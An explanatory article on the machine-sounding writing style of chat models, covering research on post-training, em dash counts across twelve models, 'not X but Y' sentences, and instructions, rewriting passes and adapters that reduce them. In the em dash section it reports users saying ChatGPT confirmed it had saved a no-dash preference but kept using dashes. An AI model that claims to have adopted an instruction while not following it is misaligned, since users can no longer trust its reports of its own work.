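# Instructing language models to avoid a machine-sounding style

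## What makes text sound machine-written, and where the style comes from

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write in a style that many readers have learned to recognise. Certain words turn up too often, sentences fall into a few patterns, and texts on unrelated subjects have much the same structure. People who use these programs for letters, articles or product pages often try to avoid this style by adding a line to the request, such as "write plainly and avoid clichés". Such a line is a *style instruction*, which concerns how to write rather than what to write about. How much it can do depends on where the style comes from, and explaining that requires some background on how developers build the models.

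### From base model to chat model

Developers first train a network to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given the prompt "What is the capital of Peru?", it may answer, or it may just as well add four more quiz questions, because quiz questions often come in lists. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a small base model that treated an instruction as the start of a document and continued writing it.

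*Post-training* is everything developers do next to turn this into a *chat model*, one that answers users and follows instructions. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Preference training follows. People, or sometimes another model, pick the better of two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the preferred one more likely. One method trains a separate "reward model" to predict those choices, then uses its scores to train the chat model. A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the chat model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model (*Large Language Models*, 2026). Researchers also call chat models "instruction-tuned" or "aligned".

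A chat model receives its instructions as text, along with the conversation. The *system prompt* is text that a developer puts before each conversation (OpenAI also calls it a developer prompt). *Custom instructions* are text that a user saves in a chat product to apply to every conversation. Neither changes the model itself, so deleting the text removes its effect.

### Three levels of style

A word, phrase, punctuation mark or pattern is a *tell* if it is much more frequent in machine text than in human text of the same genre. Its frequency in that human text is the *human baseline*. The genre has to match because a word that is ordinary in a novel can be very strange in a budget report.

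The smallest tells are words and punctuation. A model might write, "The market is a vibrant tapestry of flavours, a testament to the town's rich heritage." Someone who had been there would more likely mention the forty stalls and the smell of fish. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) measured such tells on a large scale. The researchers collected 12,000 human texts, from academic papers to film scripts, and cut two consecutive pieces of about 500 words from each. They gave six models the first piece, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024, used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often. "Tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts, whatever the genre. The em dash is another small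 tell, and there are competing theories about its origin.

Sentence structure can also make text sound machine-written. An invented example is "The council approved the plan on Monday, marking a new chapter for the town and underscoring its commitment to renewal." Everything after the comma is built on two present participles, verb forms ending in "-ing", and adds nothing a reader could check. In the comparison by Reinhart and colleagues, chat models used present participial clauses at 2 to 5 times the human rate, with GPT-4o at 5.3. They used nominalisations, nouns made from verbs or adjectives such as "development", about 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. Underuse can also be a tell. GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent ("the window was broken") only about half as often as people did. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that pronouns fell by 50% and adjectives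 rose by a third in essays that people wrote with a language model. First-hand experience tends to disappear along with the word "I".

The largest signs of machine writing are in the structure of a whole text. Suppose somebody asks whether to repot a fern in winter. The response opens by calling repotting an important part of plant care, makes three points of equal length under bold headings, and closes by promising that a little patience will be rewarded. The actual answer, "Wait until spring", is somewhere in the middle. A reader would recognize this response as machine-written even if every word in it were unremarkable, which is one reason why lists of forbidden words only partly solve the problem.

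### What professional editors object to

Frequency counts show where machine text differs from human text, but not which differences bother people. To find out, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with creative-writing training to edit 1,057 paragraphs, mostly fiction, by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The edited paragraphs form the LAMP corpus. The writers made 8,035 edits and put each into one of seven categories. Awkward word choice and phrasing accounted for 28%, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary or redundant exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. Purple prose, lack of specific detail and inconsistent tense made up nearly all the rest. In a typical edit for redundant exposition, a writer deleted a closing line in which the city "seemed to hold its breath" around the character. The writers corrected the same faults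 in similar proportions across all three models, which came from different companies, and rated the models about equally.

The prompt for these paragraphs included instructions to avoid clichés and overused tropes and to use no ornamental language. The writers still marked roughly 1,370 clichés, or more than one per paragraph of about 200 words. Chakrabarty and colleagues had no second batch written without the instructions, so we don't know how many clichés the instructions prevented.

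Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, started from the popular word for bad machine text and asked 19 people, among them writers, linguists and language-technology researchers, what they meant by it. The answers fell under three themes with seven headings:

| Theme | Headings |
|---|---|
| Information utility | Density (how much a text conveys for its length); relevance |
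| Information quality | Factuality; bias |
| Style quality | Structure (repetition and templates); coherence; tone |

Four of the seven headings concern content. When professional copy-editors then marked up news articles and short answers, problems of relevance, density and tone best predicted whether they would call a text slop. So part of what readers take for a machine *style* is a lack of content, and a style instruction cannot supply the missing facts. The LAMP writers met the same problem in the category "lack of specific detail" and fixed it by inventing the detail.

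The copy-editors in the slop study often highlighted the same passages, but they agreed barely more than chance on whether a whole text was slop. Chat models did no better at applying the label. With the editors' full guide in its prompt, GPT-5 labeled 8% of the texts as slop, while people labeled about a third, and it missed most of the texts that people had labeled. The instruction "no slop" alone therefore gives a model very little guidance.

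### Where the style comes from

Base models mostly lack this style, which suggests that chat models didn't pick it up from the text they learned to predict. Reinhart and colleagues compared base and chat versions of Llama 3, Meta's openly available model. The base versions used the grammatical features at rates close to the human ones, while the chat versions diverged sharply. The 70-billion-parameter chat model had much the same style as the 8-billion-parameter one. A simple classifier distinguished chat-model text from human text with well over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for base-model text.

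Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, studied the same question using AI-text detectors, software that estimates whether a machine wrote a text. They had base models and their post-trained versions continue human-written openings from news articles, scientific abstracts, stories, college essays and opinion pieces, at about the length of the human original. Pangram, the most accurate detector in their tests, flagged 98.5% of the continuations from post-trained models and 9.2% of those from base models. GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 84.5% and 2.9%. Since machines wrote both sets of continuations, these detectors seem to respond largely to the style that post-training adds, and much less to any general trace of machine authorship.

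Some of the gap in this comparison could come from differences in the prompts, as Anand and colleagues acknowledge. The base models received raw text to continue, while the chat models received a request in chat form ("Write a news article about...") together with the opening words they had to use. As a control, the researchers gave both versions of three models the same raw text. The post-trained version still drew more flags, by 50.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 30.8 for Qwen2.5 7B and 89.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The difference for Qwen is only about a third of the headline gap, so the headline figure probably overstates the effect of post-training in some models. The control is also imperfect, because chat models write noticeably worse from raw text.

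The same team removed one direction from each model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to each word. This sharply lowered Pangram's detection rate in most of the 11 models tested. The paper's table shows drops of 73 to 98 points in seven of them, though its text says eight. This is good evidence that a large part of the style comes from something specific inside the post-trained model. However, the direction affects more than style, because the edited models also lost some fluency and relevance.

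Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, suspected that models overuse words like "tapestry" because of the people who compare answers during training. They had the base and chat versions of a small Llama model continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in the chat model's. They then recruited raters from countries like those where AI companies often hire for this work, and showed them pairs of abstracts of equal length, one with many overused words and one with few. The raters chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. That is a tiny preference, and it comes from the roughly half of participants who passed the attention checks. But preference training uses very many comparisons, so a preference too slight for any rater to notice can become a habit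 in the model. A reward in OpenAI's training spread the odd word "goblin" in a related way. Juzek and Ward measured the raters' preference but did not train a model on it to see whether the words would appear.

Post-training can also make a tell less common. In a small test in *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes in about 8,000 words, and the chat version produced none. The effect depends on the training data developers use. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) studied Olmo 3, whose developers publish a copy of the model after each training stage. For each copy, they drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how far the answers differed in meaning. One version of the model, trained on worked reasoning from only two other models, lost 62% of the base model's variety during supervised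 fine-tuning. Another, trained on data from broader sources, had lost 38% by the end of that stage and lost another 23% of the original variety in the preference stage. Both ended up with little more than a third of the original variety.

Variety across answers is different from style, but two of the findings are relevant here. After post-training, the range of meaning shrank while the range of wording held steady or grew, so the models expressed the same few ideas in many different words. In story writing, a judge model preferred the post-trained versions to the base version in more than 97% of comparisons. Developers have a good reason to accept the sameness because each individual answer is better.

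The evidence from these studies points in a consistent direction, but none of them isolates the cause. Anand and colleagues list the example answers, preference data, safety policies and formatting conventions as candidates, and say the original training text may also contribute. The models compared are also fairly small and a few generations old, because the companies with the strongest models do not release their base versions.

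### What this means for an instruction

Machine-sounding style is a trained default. A chat model assigns probabilities to the possible next words for each word it writes, and post-training has shifted those probabilities towards the phrasing typical of that style. A style instruction is part of the text from which the model calculates the probabilities, so it can shift them back during a conversation. The default stays in the model, though, so the instruction has to counteract it in every new conversation.

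Several of the results above show models keeping their default style despite a request. Reinhart and colleagues gave models 500 words by a human author and explicitly asked them to match the style, but GPT-4o still used participial clauses at five times the human rate. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that models raised the share of adjectives by 40% to 87% when asked to make only minimal edits to a person's essay. Six models in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) kept recognisable styles of their own even when imitating particular people. Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes made at the time of writing cannot repair the loss of variety on their own. But their experiment only switched off the model's written-out reasoning, and they did not try asking for a different style.

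There is also reason to expect instructions to have some effect, because the post-training that instilled the machine-sounding style also taught the model to follow requests. A base model given "avoid clichés" may well continue with more writing advice. How much instructions can change the style has to be tested case by case.

Prompting is one of four ways to change a model's style. A user or developer can change the prompt, which takes a minute and leaves the model unchanged. Whoever runs the model can change the sampling, the step that picks each word from the likely candidates, for instance by blocking certain words. A developer can change the training so that the default style is different and nobody has to ask for it. Anyone with access to a model's internal activations can alter them while it writes, as Anand and colleagues did.

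## The em dash

The em dash is the long dash, about as wide as a capital M, that can replace a comma, a colon or a pair of brackets. It is the easiest sign of machine-sounding writing to study, because a program can count em dashes exactly and so check whether an instruction against them worked.

Language models' heavy use of em dashes is fairly recent. In *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, the blogger Sean Goedecke points out that GPT-3.5, OpenAI's November 2022 model, hardly used them. GPT-4o, from 2024, used about ten times as many, and GPT-4.1 used even more.

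### Requests that failed

Many users told ChatGPT to stop using em dashes, but for a long time this had little effect. On OpenAI's forum, the user who started the thread *ChatGPT’s failure to follow persistent instruction relating to long em dashes* had stated the rule several times. ChatGPT repeatedly confirmed that it had saved the preference, but kept using dashes in the same conversation. Another user in the thread would select a sentence, ask ChatGPT to remove the dash, and get back a sentence with a dash in it. A contributor to *Please make it stop using em dashes!* found that reminders worked for about two drafts. A company that used GPT to answer customers complained in *Cannot get responses to not include dashes and em dashes* that the dashes made this "less discreet".

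Some users reported success. One wrote in the same thread that a line at the end of the system prompt worked through the API, which developers use in their own programs, but not in ChatGPT. Another forum member told the model to play a student who would fail the course for using a single dash. Two essays written this way had no dashes, while two written without the prompt had five and eight. But the dash-free essays came from a different ChatGPT persona, Monday, so the prompt may not be the reason they had none. Forum threads also attract reports of failure, since people whose instructions worked have little reason to post.

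Users are frustrated partly because an instruction can prevent most em dashes and still seem to fail. If a model would normally put ten dashes in an essay, and the instruction independently prevents each one with a probability of 90%, about two essays in three will still contain at least one. A user who asked for none will conclude that the instruction doesn't work.

### What Altman announced

On 14 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if a user's custom instructions told it to. He called this a "small-but-happy win" and said "it finally does what it's supposed to do", but gave no figures. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em-dash habit, because punctuation matters*, which reprinted the post, warned that a request typed into the conversation might still fail.

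Altman was claiming better compliance, meaning fewer dashes once a user has asked for none. OpenAI did not say that it had changed how often ChatGPT uses them by default. According to heise's *Sam Altman*, the company added on Threads that the improvement depended on an explicit instruction. Emails written with ChatGPT by people who had never opened the settings would have contained as many dashes as before.

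Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* connected the change to GPT-5.1, a new model that OpenAI was promoting as better at following instructions in general. It also reported that users were replying to Altman with examples of ChatGPT still breaking the rule. OpenAI had marked the change by having ChatGPT apologise for "ruining the em dash", in an apology that contained an em dash.

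### Twelve models, with and without formatting

*The Last Fingerprint*, by the independent researcher E. M. Freeburg, measures how far instructions reduce language models' use of em dashes. The experiments began with markdown, a notation that chat models use constantly. It marks formatting with ordinary characters, such as asterisks around bold text and hyphens in front of list items.

In February and March 2026, Freeburg had twelve chat models from five companies write 1,000-word essays on ten everyday topics. The plain prompt only asked for the essay. A second prompt also told the model to write "in flowing prose paragraphs only", with no markdown, headers, bullet points, bold text or lists. It did not mention dashes. Each model wrote about 10,000 words per prompt, except Gemini 2.5 Pro, which covered only three topics because Google limited the number of requests. The table gives em dashes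 per 1,000 words.

| Model | Company | Plain prompt | Markdown banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 8.29 | 1.31 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7.51 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | OpenAI | 4.16 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 4.12 | 2.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 3.53 | 0.00 |
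| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the second prompt, eleven models used no markdown, and Claude Haiku 3.5 used it about once per 1,000 words. Of the ten models that used em dashes by default, five kept most of them, including GPT-4.1, whose rate fell by only 14%. The other five cut their use by about 80% or more. Claude Opus 4.6 used 98% fewer dashes even though the prompt never mentioned them, so a request about formatting can also change a model's punctuation.

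Default em dash use also fell across OpenAI's models, from 10.62 in GPT-4.1 to 1.43 in GPT-5.4. Freeburg tested no OpenAI model between the two, so the figures don't show whether GPT-5.1, the model current when Altman made his announcement, still used many dashes by default.

Whether 10.62 dashes per 1,000 words is a lot depends on the comparison. For a human baseline, Freeburg counted the dashes in eight published essays of criticism, journalism and technical writing. They averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one essayist used dashes more often than any of the models. According to *The Em Dash*, a 99% Invisible podcast episode on the mark's history, *Jane Eyre* has one dash every ninety words, or about 11 per 1,000, which is close to GPT-4.1's rate.

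GPT-4o, which forum users complained about, used em dashes barely more often than the published essays did on average. But people were using it for emails, school essays and customer service, and few people use as many dashes in those as a magazine critic does. In some genres almost any dash is unusual. Czuma (2026), in *Em-ergence of the em-dash*, searched the Discussion sections of 69,632 medical preprints, papers posted before peer review. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.23% of these sections contained an em dash. The share stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025, which fits the date when OpenAI's models began using em dashes often. In the first four months of 2026 it was 20.9%. These figures cover a whole literature, and Czuma stresses that they cannot be used to identify which papers people wrote with a model.

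### Banning the dash by name

An instruction to avoid markdown does not forbid em dashes, so Freeburg repeated the test on four models with a third prompt, which banned markdown and added "Do not use em dashes." The figures are again dashes per 1,000 words.

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 11.51 | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 |
| Markdown banned | 8.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 |
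| Markdown and dashes banned | 3.86 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 |

A 1,000-word essay by GPT-4.1 had eleven or twelve dashes by default, about eight when the prompt banned markdown, and about four when it also banned dashes by name. Together, the two bans removed two thirds of the dashes. The forum users were therefore right that the instruction failed to eliminate dashes, although it reduced them considerably.

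Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both dropped to zero em dashes, but by default GPT-5.4 used less than one per essay and Claude Opus 4.6 used more than eight. The markdown ban had already removed nearly all of Claude Opus 4.6's dashes before Freeburg added the explicit ban. Freeburg never tried "Do not use em dashes" on its own, which is closer to what most people type.

The second experiment repeated two prompts from the first, which gives an idea of how much the numbers vary by chance. GPT-5.4's default rate was 1.43 in one run and 0.75 in the other. The markdown ban cut GPT-4.1's dashes by 14% the first time and by 29% the second. The work is by one researcher, who used ten essays per prompt and gave no margins of error. Chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, but it could explain a difference of one dash per 1,000 words.

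In a smaller test, the four models were asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics. GPT-4.1's default rate rose to 14.03 dashes per 1,000 words, and its rate under the explicit ban was 6.97, up from 3.86 in the short essays. Claude Opus 4.6's default rate also rose, to 12.91, but it used no dashes under either ban. GPT-4.1's three essays under the explicit ban totaled 9,331 words, although the prompts requested 15,000, and contained about 65 dashes, or about 22 per essay.

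Freeburg attributes the higher rates to longer texts needing more transitions, where dashes tend to appear. More transitions would raise the total number of dashes, but they would raise the rate per 1,000 words only if they also came closer together, and nobody counted them. Freeburg also didn't report where in the essays the dashes fell, so it's unclear whether GPT-4.1 used them more often as it wrote on or from the first paragraph.

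Most of these models are now out of date. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, as it had announced in January (OpenAI, 2026), so GPT-4.1 was leaving the product at about the time of the experiments. Developers can use both models and GPT-4o mini until OpenAI shuts them down on 14 January 2027, but the company now directs developers to its GPT-6 models. GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 as retired. Claude Opus 4.6 is still available, but Anthropic has released several newer models, up to Claude Fable 5.2. Google followed its Gemini 2.5 models with Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026, and DeepSeek released V4 in April. The figures are good evidence that models from the same period responded very differently to the same ban,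 but they don't reliably show what a model will do today.

### Why the dash?

Nobody outside the companies that build language models knows for certain why the models use the em dash so often. The three main explanations are markdown, old books and the taste of the people who rate answers.

Freeburg argues that language models' em dash habit comes from markdown. Much of the well-organised text on the web, such as software documentation on GitHub and answers on Stack Overflow, uses this notation, in which hyphens introduce list items and a row of them separates sections. A model trained on such text learns to associate dashes with boundaries between units of meaning. When a prompt forbids headings and bullet points, the em dash is the one boundary mark that ordinary prose still allows. Post-training then makes models use it more or less often, which is why the rates differ so much between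 companies. Freeburg acknowledges that the em dash has no function in markdown, so the argument depends on the model carrying a habit over from hyphens to em dashes.

The experiments fit this account, but they fit others equally well. GPT-4.1 would also resist a ban if its post-training had rewarded dashes simply because raters liked them. Freeburg replies that other marks of educated prose, such as semicolons, don't resist in the same way, but the study counted only dashes and markdown features. The account also doesn't easily explain why GPT-3.5 hardly used the em dash, since GitHub and Stack Exchange were already standard sources of training text before that model. The theory attributes a high rate to post-training that amplified the tendency and a rate of zero to post-training that suppressed it, so almost any result would agree with it. Freeburg lists this among the study's limitations.

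Goedecke suggests that models may have picked up the em dash from old books. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, AI companies began scanning printed books to get more good text. Court filings show that Anthropic started in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. If many of those books were old, the models would have been trained on more dashes, because dash use in English peaked around 1860. He calls this speculation and asks why, if models learned their punctuation from Victorian prose, the rest of their writing doesn't sound like *Moby-Dick*.

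The theory also has trouble explaining how many dashes GPT-4.1 uses. In the punctuation study Goedecke relies on, dash use peaked in 1860 at about 3.5 per 1,000 words, compared with about 2.5 in recent decades. GPT-4.1 used three times as many as the average text of 1860, so even training only on Victorian books would not fully explain its rate.

The third explanation comes from Altman, who should know. "A lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", he told the podcaster Theo Von, in a clip included in 99% Invisible's episode. He also said that there were now too many and that OpenAI should fix it. Fortune (2025) covered the interview that July, four months before his announcement about custom instructions. Altman did not explain how OpenAI had "added" them, and the episode's reporter doubted that his answer fully explained the dashes. It also covers only OpenAI, although Anthropic's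 and DeepSeek's models used plenty of dashes too. Those companies' raters may have had the same taste, or the models may have learned to use dashes from text written by other models, which Goedecke thinks happens to some extent with all recent models.

There is evidence against one version of the rater theory, in which some people suspected that the dashes came from the local English of African countries such as Kenya and Nigeria, where OpenAI hired many of its raters. Goedecke checked a collection of Nigerian English and found dashes at 0.022% of words, less than a tenth of the usual rate.

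Post-training probably accounts for most of the difference in how often models use em dashes, whatever led them to use the dash in the first place. The Llama comparison supports part of this, since the base model produced four dashes and the chat model none. At the base model's rate, the chat model's 9,241 words would have contained four or five, so Meta's post-training probably removed them. Markdown features also fell, from 28 to 5.

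The comparison is much weaker as evidence for the markdown theory. Freeburg takes the four dashes as a sign of a tendency learned from the training text. But they amount to 0.49 per 1,000 words, near the bottom of the human range and less than a sixth of the human average. Any model that had learned to imitate ordinary English would produce a few. Post-training also lowers the rate in Llama models, so they cannot show how training at another company raised it to 10 or more. Showing that would require the base version of a model like GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has not released.

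## The "not X but Y" sentence

Sentence patterns are harder to count than em dashes because the same words can be useful in one place and empty in another. The best-known pattern in machine text denies one claim and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a bakery. It is a celebration of community." Variants include "not only X but Y" and "not just X, but Y". The pattern is popularly called "negative parallelism", a name Pew Research Center also used when it counted examples on web pages.

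Classical rhetoric calls this figure *epanorthosis*, from a Greek word for "a further straightening". Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, explains that speakers use it to strengthen, soften or withdraw something they have just said. Cicero told the Roman Senate that the conspirator Catiline was still alive, then corrected himself by saying that Catiline even came into the Senate. Quintilian, who taught rhetoric a century later, noted that second thoughts of this kind make a speech seem unprepared and the speaker less calculating.

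Cicero was correcting his own statement, whereas the bakery sentence corrects something nobody had said. Linguists use the broader term *contrastive negation* for any sentence that denies one thing and offers another in its place. Silvennoinen, in *Not only apples but also oranges*, points out that the denied half is logically redundant, so a writer needs another reason to include it. Usually the reason is that the reader may believe the denied claim. "The clinic is not on Mill Street. It is on Mill Lane" helps patients who have been going to the wrong street.

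People use such sentences often, and much more in some genres than in others. Silvennoinen checked 33,689 negative words in British newspapers and recorded conversations by hand and found 2,886 contrastive negations. Editorials had 20.3 per 10,000 words, conversations 13.0, news reports 7.2 and sports reports 5.6. When one claim simply replaced another, the most common form in both speech and print was "It isn't X, it's Y", which many readers now take as a sign of AI.

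### Dividing by the human rate

Because the human baseline varies so much, Boggia, an Italian teacher and trainer, compares models with people genre by genre. The Epanorthosis Index is the model's rate in a genre divided by the human rate in the same genre, so an index of 1 means that the model uses the pattern as often as people do. In oratory, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and the human speakers 14.9 times, which gives an index of about 2.2.

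The models were three sizes of Anthropic's Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus). The prompts did not mention the pattern. The human texts included Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange answers, John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* and speeches by Lincoln and Jefferson. Boggia calculated the index from unrounded rates.

| Genre | Human rate | Model rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
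| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

In informal answers, the models used the pattern only about a fifth as often as people did. A plain average would hide this, since indexes of 2.2 and 0.2 average 1.2, which is close to the human level of 1. Boggia therefore proposes averaging the absolute value of each index's logarithm, so that using the pattern twice as often as people counts as the same size of error as using it half as often.

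The sample was small, with 17 pieces of model text and 19 of human text in oratory. To test whether the gaps could be due to chance, Boggia shuffled the labels "human" and "model" among the pieces 5,000 times. A gap as large as the real one appeared in about 3% of shuffles for oratory and 5% for informal answers. But Boggia tested seven genres, and even if models and people did not differ in any of them, the chance of at least one result at the 5% level would be about 30%. The usual strict correction divides the 5% threshold by seven, which gives about 0.7%, and both results are well above that. Boggia acknowledges this and calls the results suggestive.

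The oratory figure also averages three models with very different rates. Haiku used the pattern 15 times per 10,000 words, almost exactly the human rate, while Sonnet used it 37 times and Opus 46. The human speeches were a century or more old, and Boggia suspects that their denser rhetoric explains part of the gap. That seems backwards, because if old speeches use the pattern more than modern ones, they raise the human rate and make the gap look smaller than it is.

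### One added line

Boggia switched to Italian to test a style instruction. Each of the three models wrote speeches, promotional texts and argumentative essays on four topics, first from a neutral prompt and then from the same prompt with an added line. That line told the model to write affirmatively and to avoid denying one description in order to replace it with a stronger one. This produced 72 texts, 12 for each combination of genre and prompt. The rates are again per 10,000 words.

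| Genre | Neutral prompt | With the instruction | Reduction | Human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | about 14 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | about 12 |
| Promotion | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | not measured |

The drops in oratory and argument are probably real, since shuffling the labels produced gaps that large only 3% and 0.4% of the time. For promotion, the figure was 43%, so chance could easily explain that drop.

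Under the instruction, none of the three models used the pattern at the human rate. Sonnet and Opus dropped to zero, while Haiku's rate only halved. If the three wrote about the same number of words, Haiku must still have used the pattern about 33 times per 10,000 words in speeches, more than twice the human rate, and 52 times in essays, more than four times the human rate. Only the average across the models was roughly human, at 10.9 against a human rate of 14 in oratory and 17.2 against 12 in argument. Boggia concludes that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate. Dolan (2026), in *One of AI's most annoying writing habits has a 2,000-year-old history*, a news report on the study, likewise wrote that some of the methods had come close to human rates.

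A zero count in a short text can mean little, because someone who uses the pattern 14 times per 10,000 words uses it only about once every 700 words. But Sonnet and Opus wrote 16 speeches and essays between them under the instruction. If each was 300 words long, a person writing at Boggia's human rates would have used the pattern about six times in that much text. So the larger models do seem to have treated the instruction as a ban. That reading was correct, because the instruction was to avoid the pattern, with no mention of using it as often as a person would.

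### Six drafts, a second pass and an adapter

Boggia also tried three methods that take more work than adding a line to the prompt. In the first, a program collects six drafts, counts the pattern in each and keeps the one with the lowest rate. In the second, a model rewrites the finished draft in affirmative sentences.

The third method adds a small trained component, a LoRA adapter, to the model. The model's own weights stay fixed, and the adapter adds a correction to them. Whoever runs the model can detach the adapter or set its strength anywhere from zero to full. Boggia trained the adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The table shows the rates in Italian text before and after each method.

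| Method | Oratory | Promotion | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction | 39.6 → 10.9 | 32.3 → 16.8 | 56.9 → 17.2 |
| Best of six drafts | 22.5 → 0.0 | 82.1 → 33.6 | 75.0 → 29.1 |
| Rewriting pass | 22.5 → 0.0 | 82.1 → 0.0 | 75.0 → 0.0 |
| Adapter, three-quarter strength | 64.5 → 0.0 | 68.5 → 7.7 | 51.3 → 12.3 |
| Adapter, full strength | 64.5 → 0.0 | 68.5 → 14.1 | 51.3 → 0.0 |

These numbers are too rough to rank the methods. The starting rate in oratory ranges from 22.5 to 64.5, the adapter and the instruction were tested on different models, and every row but the first uses only two prompts per genre, with no significance test. Still, only the rewriting pass reached zero in all three genres. Part of the reason is probably that a model revising a draft has the offending sentences in its input, while a model writing a first draft does not. Choosing among six drafts can't help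 much when all six contain the pattern, as apparently happened with the promotional texts.

The draft-picking method is also circular, because the same program chose the draft and then scored it. A draft could be picked and score well by making the same empty contrast in a form the program doesn't recognise. Boggia's Italian program looked for "not X but Y" and close variants. It did not look for "X, not Y", as in "a celebration, not a bakery".

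Revision can add "X, not Y" sentences. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026), models wrote research papers from real titles and abstracts, then revised them in response to a critical review. In one set of papers, GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, used "rather than" slightly less often in its revisions than in its drafts, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words. In a smaller set, Claude Opus 5.5's rate of "X, not Y" rose from 0.07 to 0.32. The models seldom swapped one form for the other within a sentence. The revision prompts did not include instructions about contrasts, so a request to remove them may well work better.

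Instructions that don't mention style can also change how often a model uses "not X but Y". Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed a public collection of model answers from 2023, each written under a principle chosen at random. Compared with models told to be helpful, models told to be honest had 34% higher odds of using "not X but Y" and 32% lower odds of using "not only X but Y". A line about honesty in the system prompt may therefore lead to slightly more of the first form and less of the second.

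### Why the first adapter failed

Boggia trained a first adapter with direct preference optimisation on 570 pairs, each containing an emphatic passage and a plain paraphrase. The adapter learned to prefer the plain version in most pairs, but in new texts the "not X but Y" pattern became slightly more common, rising from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words.

This method rewards a model for widening the gap in probability between two given answers, which doesn't guarantee plainer writing. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100 chance of writing an emphatic "not X but Y" sentence and a 1 in 1,000 chance of writing its plain paraphrase. Training might lower the first to 1 in 10,000 and the second to 1 in 2,000. The model now ranks the pair correctly, but it is half as likely as before to write the plain sentence. The lost probability goes to sentences outside the training pairs, which may include other "not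 X but Y" sentences. This is compatible with Boggia's explanation that the adapter learned to rank the pairs without changing how the model wrote.

The second adapter was trained by supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions alone, and the rate dropped from 75.4 to 1.7. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the second adapter also had 797 pairs and twice the rank, a measure of its capacity. The rise of 8.6 with the first adapter could be chance, because Qwen's rate without any adapter was 75.4 in one run and 61.4 in another.

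Adjusting the strength of the second adapter worked, but unevenly. In oratory, the rate dropped from 64.5 to 33.3 at quarter strength and to zero at half strength, so the setting that matches the human rate of 14 lies between the two. In promotion, quarter strength first raised the rate from 68.5 to 96.0. In argument, three-quarter strength gave 12.3, almost exactly the human rate of 12, but this result comes from 12 essays, and a few more or fewer such sentences would have removed the match. Boggia measured only how often the pattern occurred and checked informally that the texts still made sense.

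### What the program counts

The words "not" and "but" occur together in corrections and also in ordinary contrasts, such as "It did not rain, but we stayed in", and the two uses are hard to tell apart. To check the Italian counting program, Boggia and a second reader marked the genuine corrections in 206 passages of about 150 words each, 180 by people and 26 by models. They agreed on 66% of the candidates before settling their differences.

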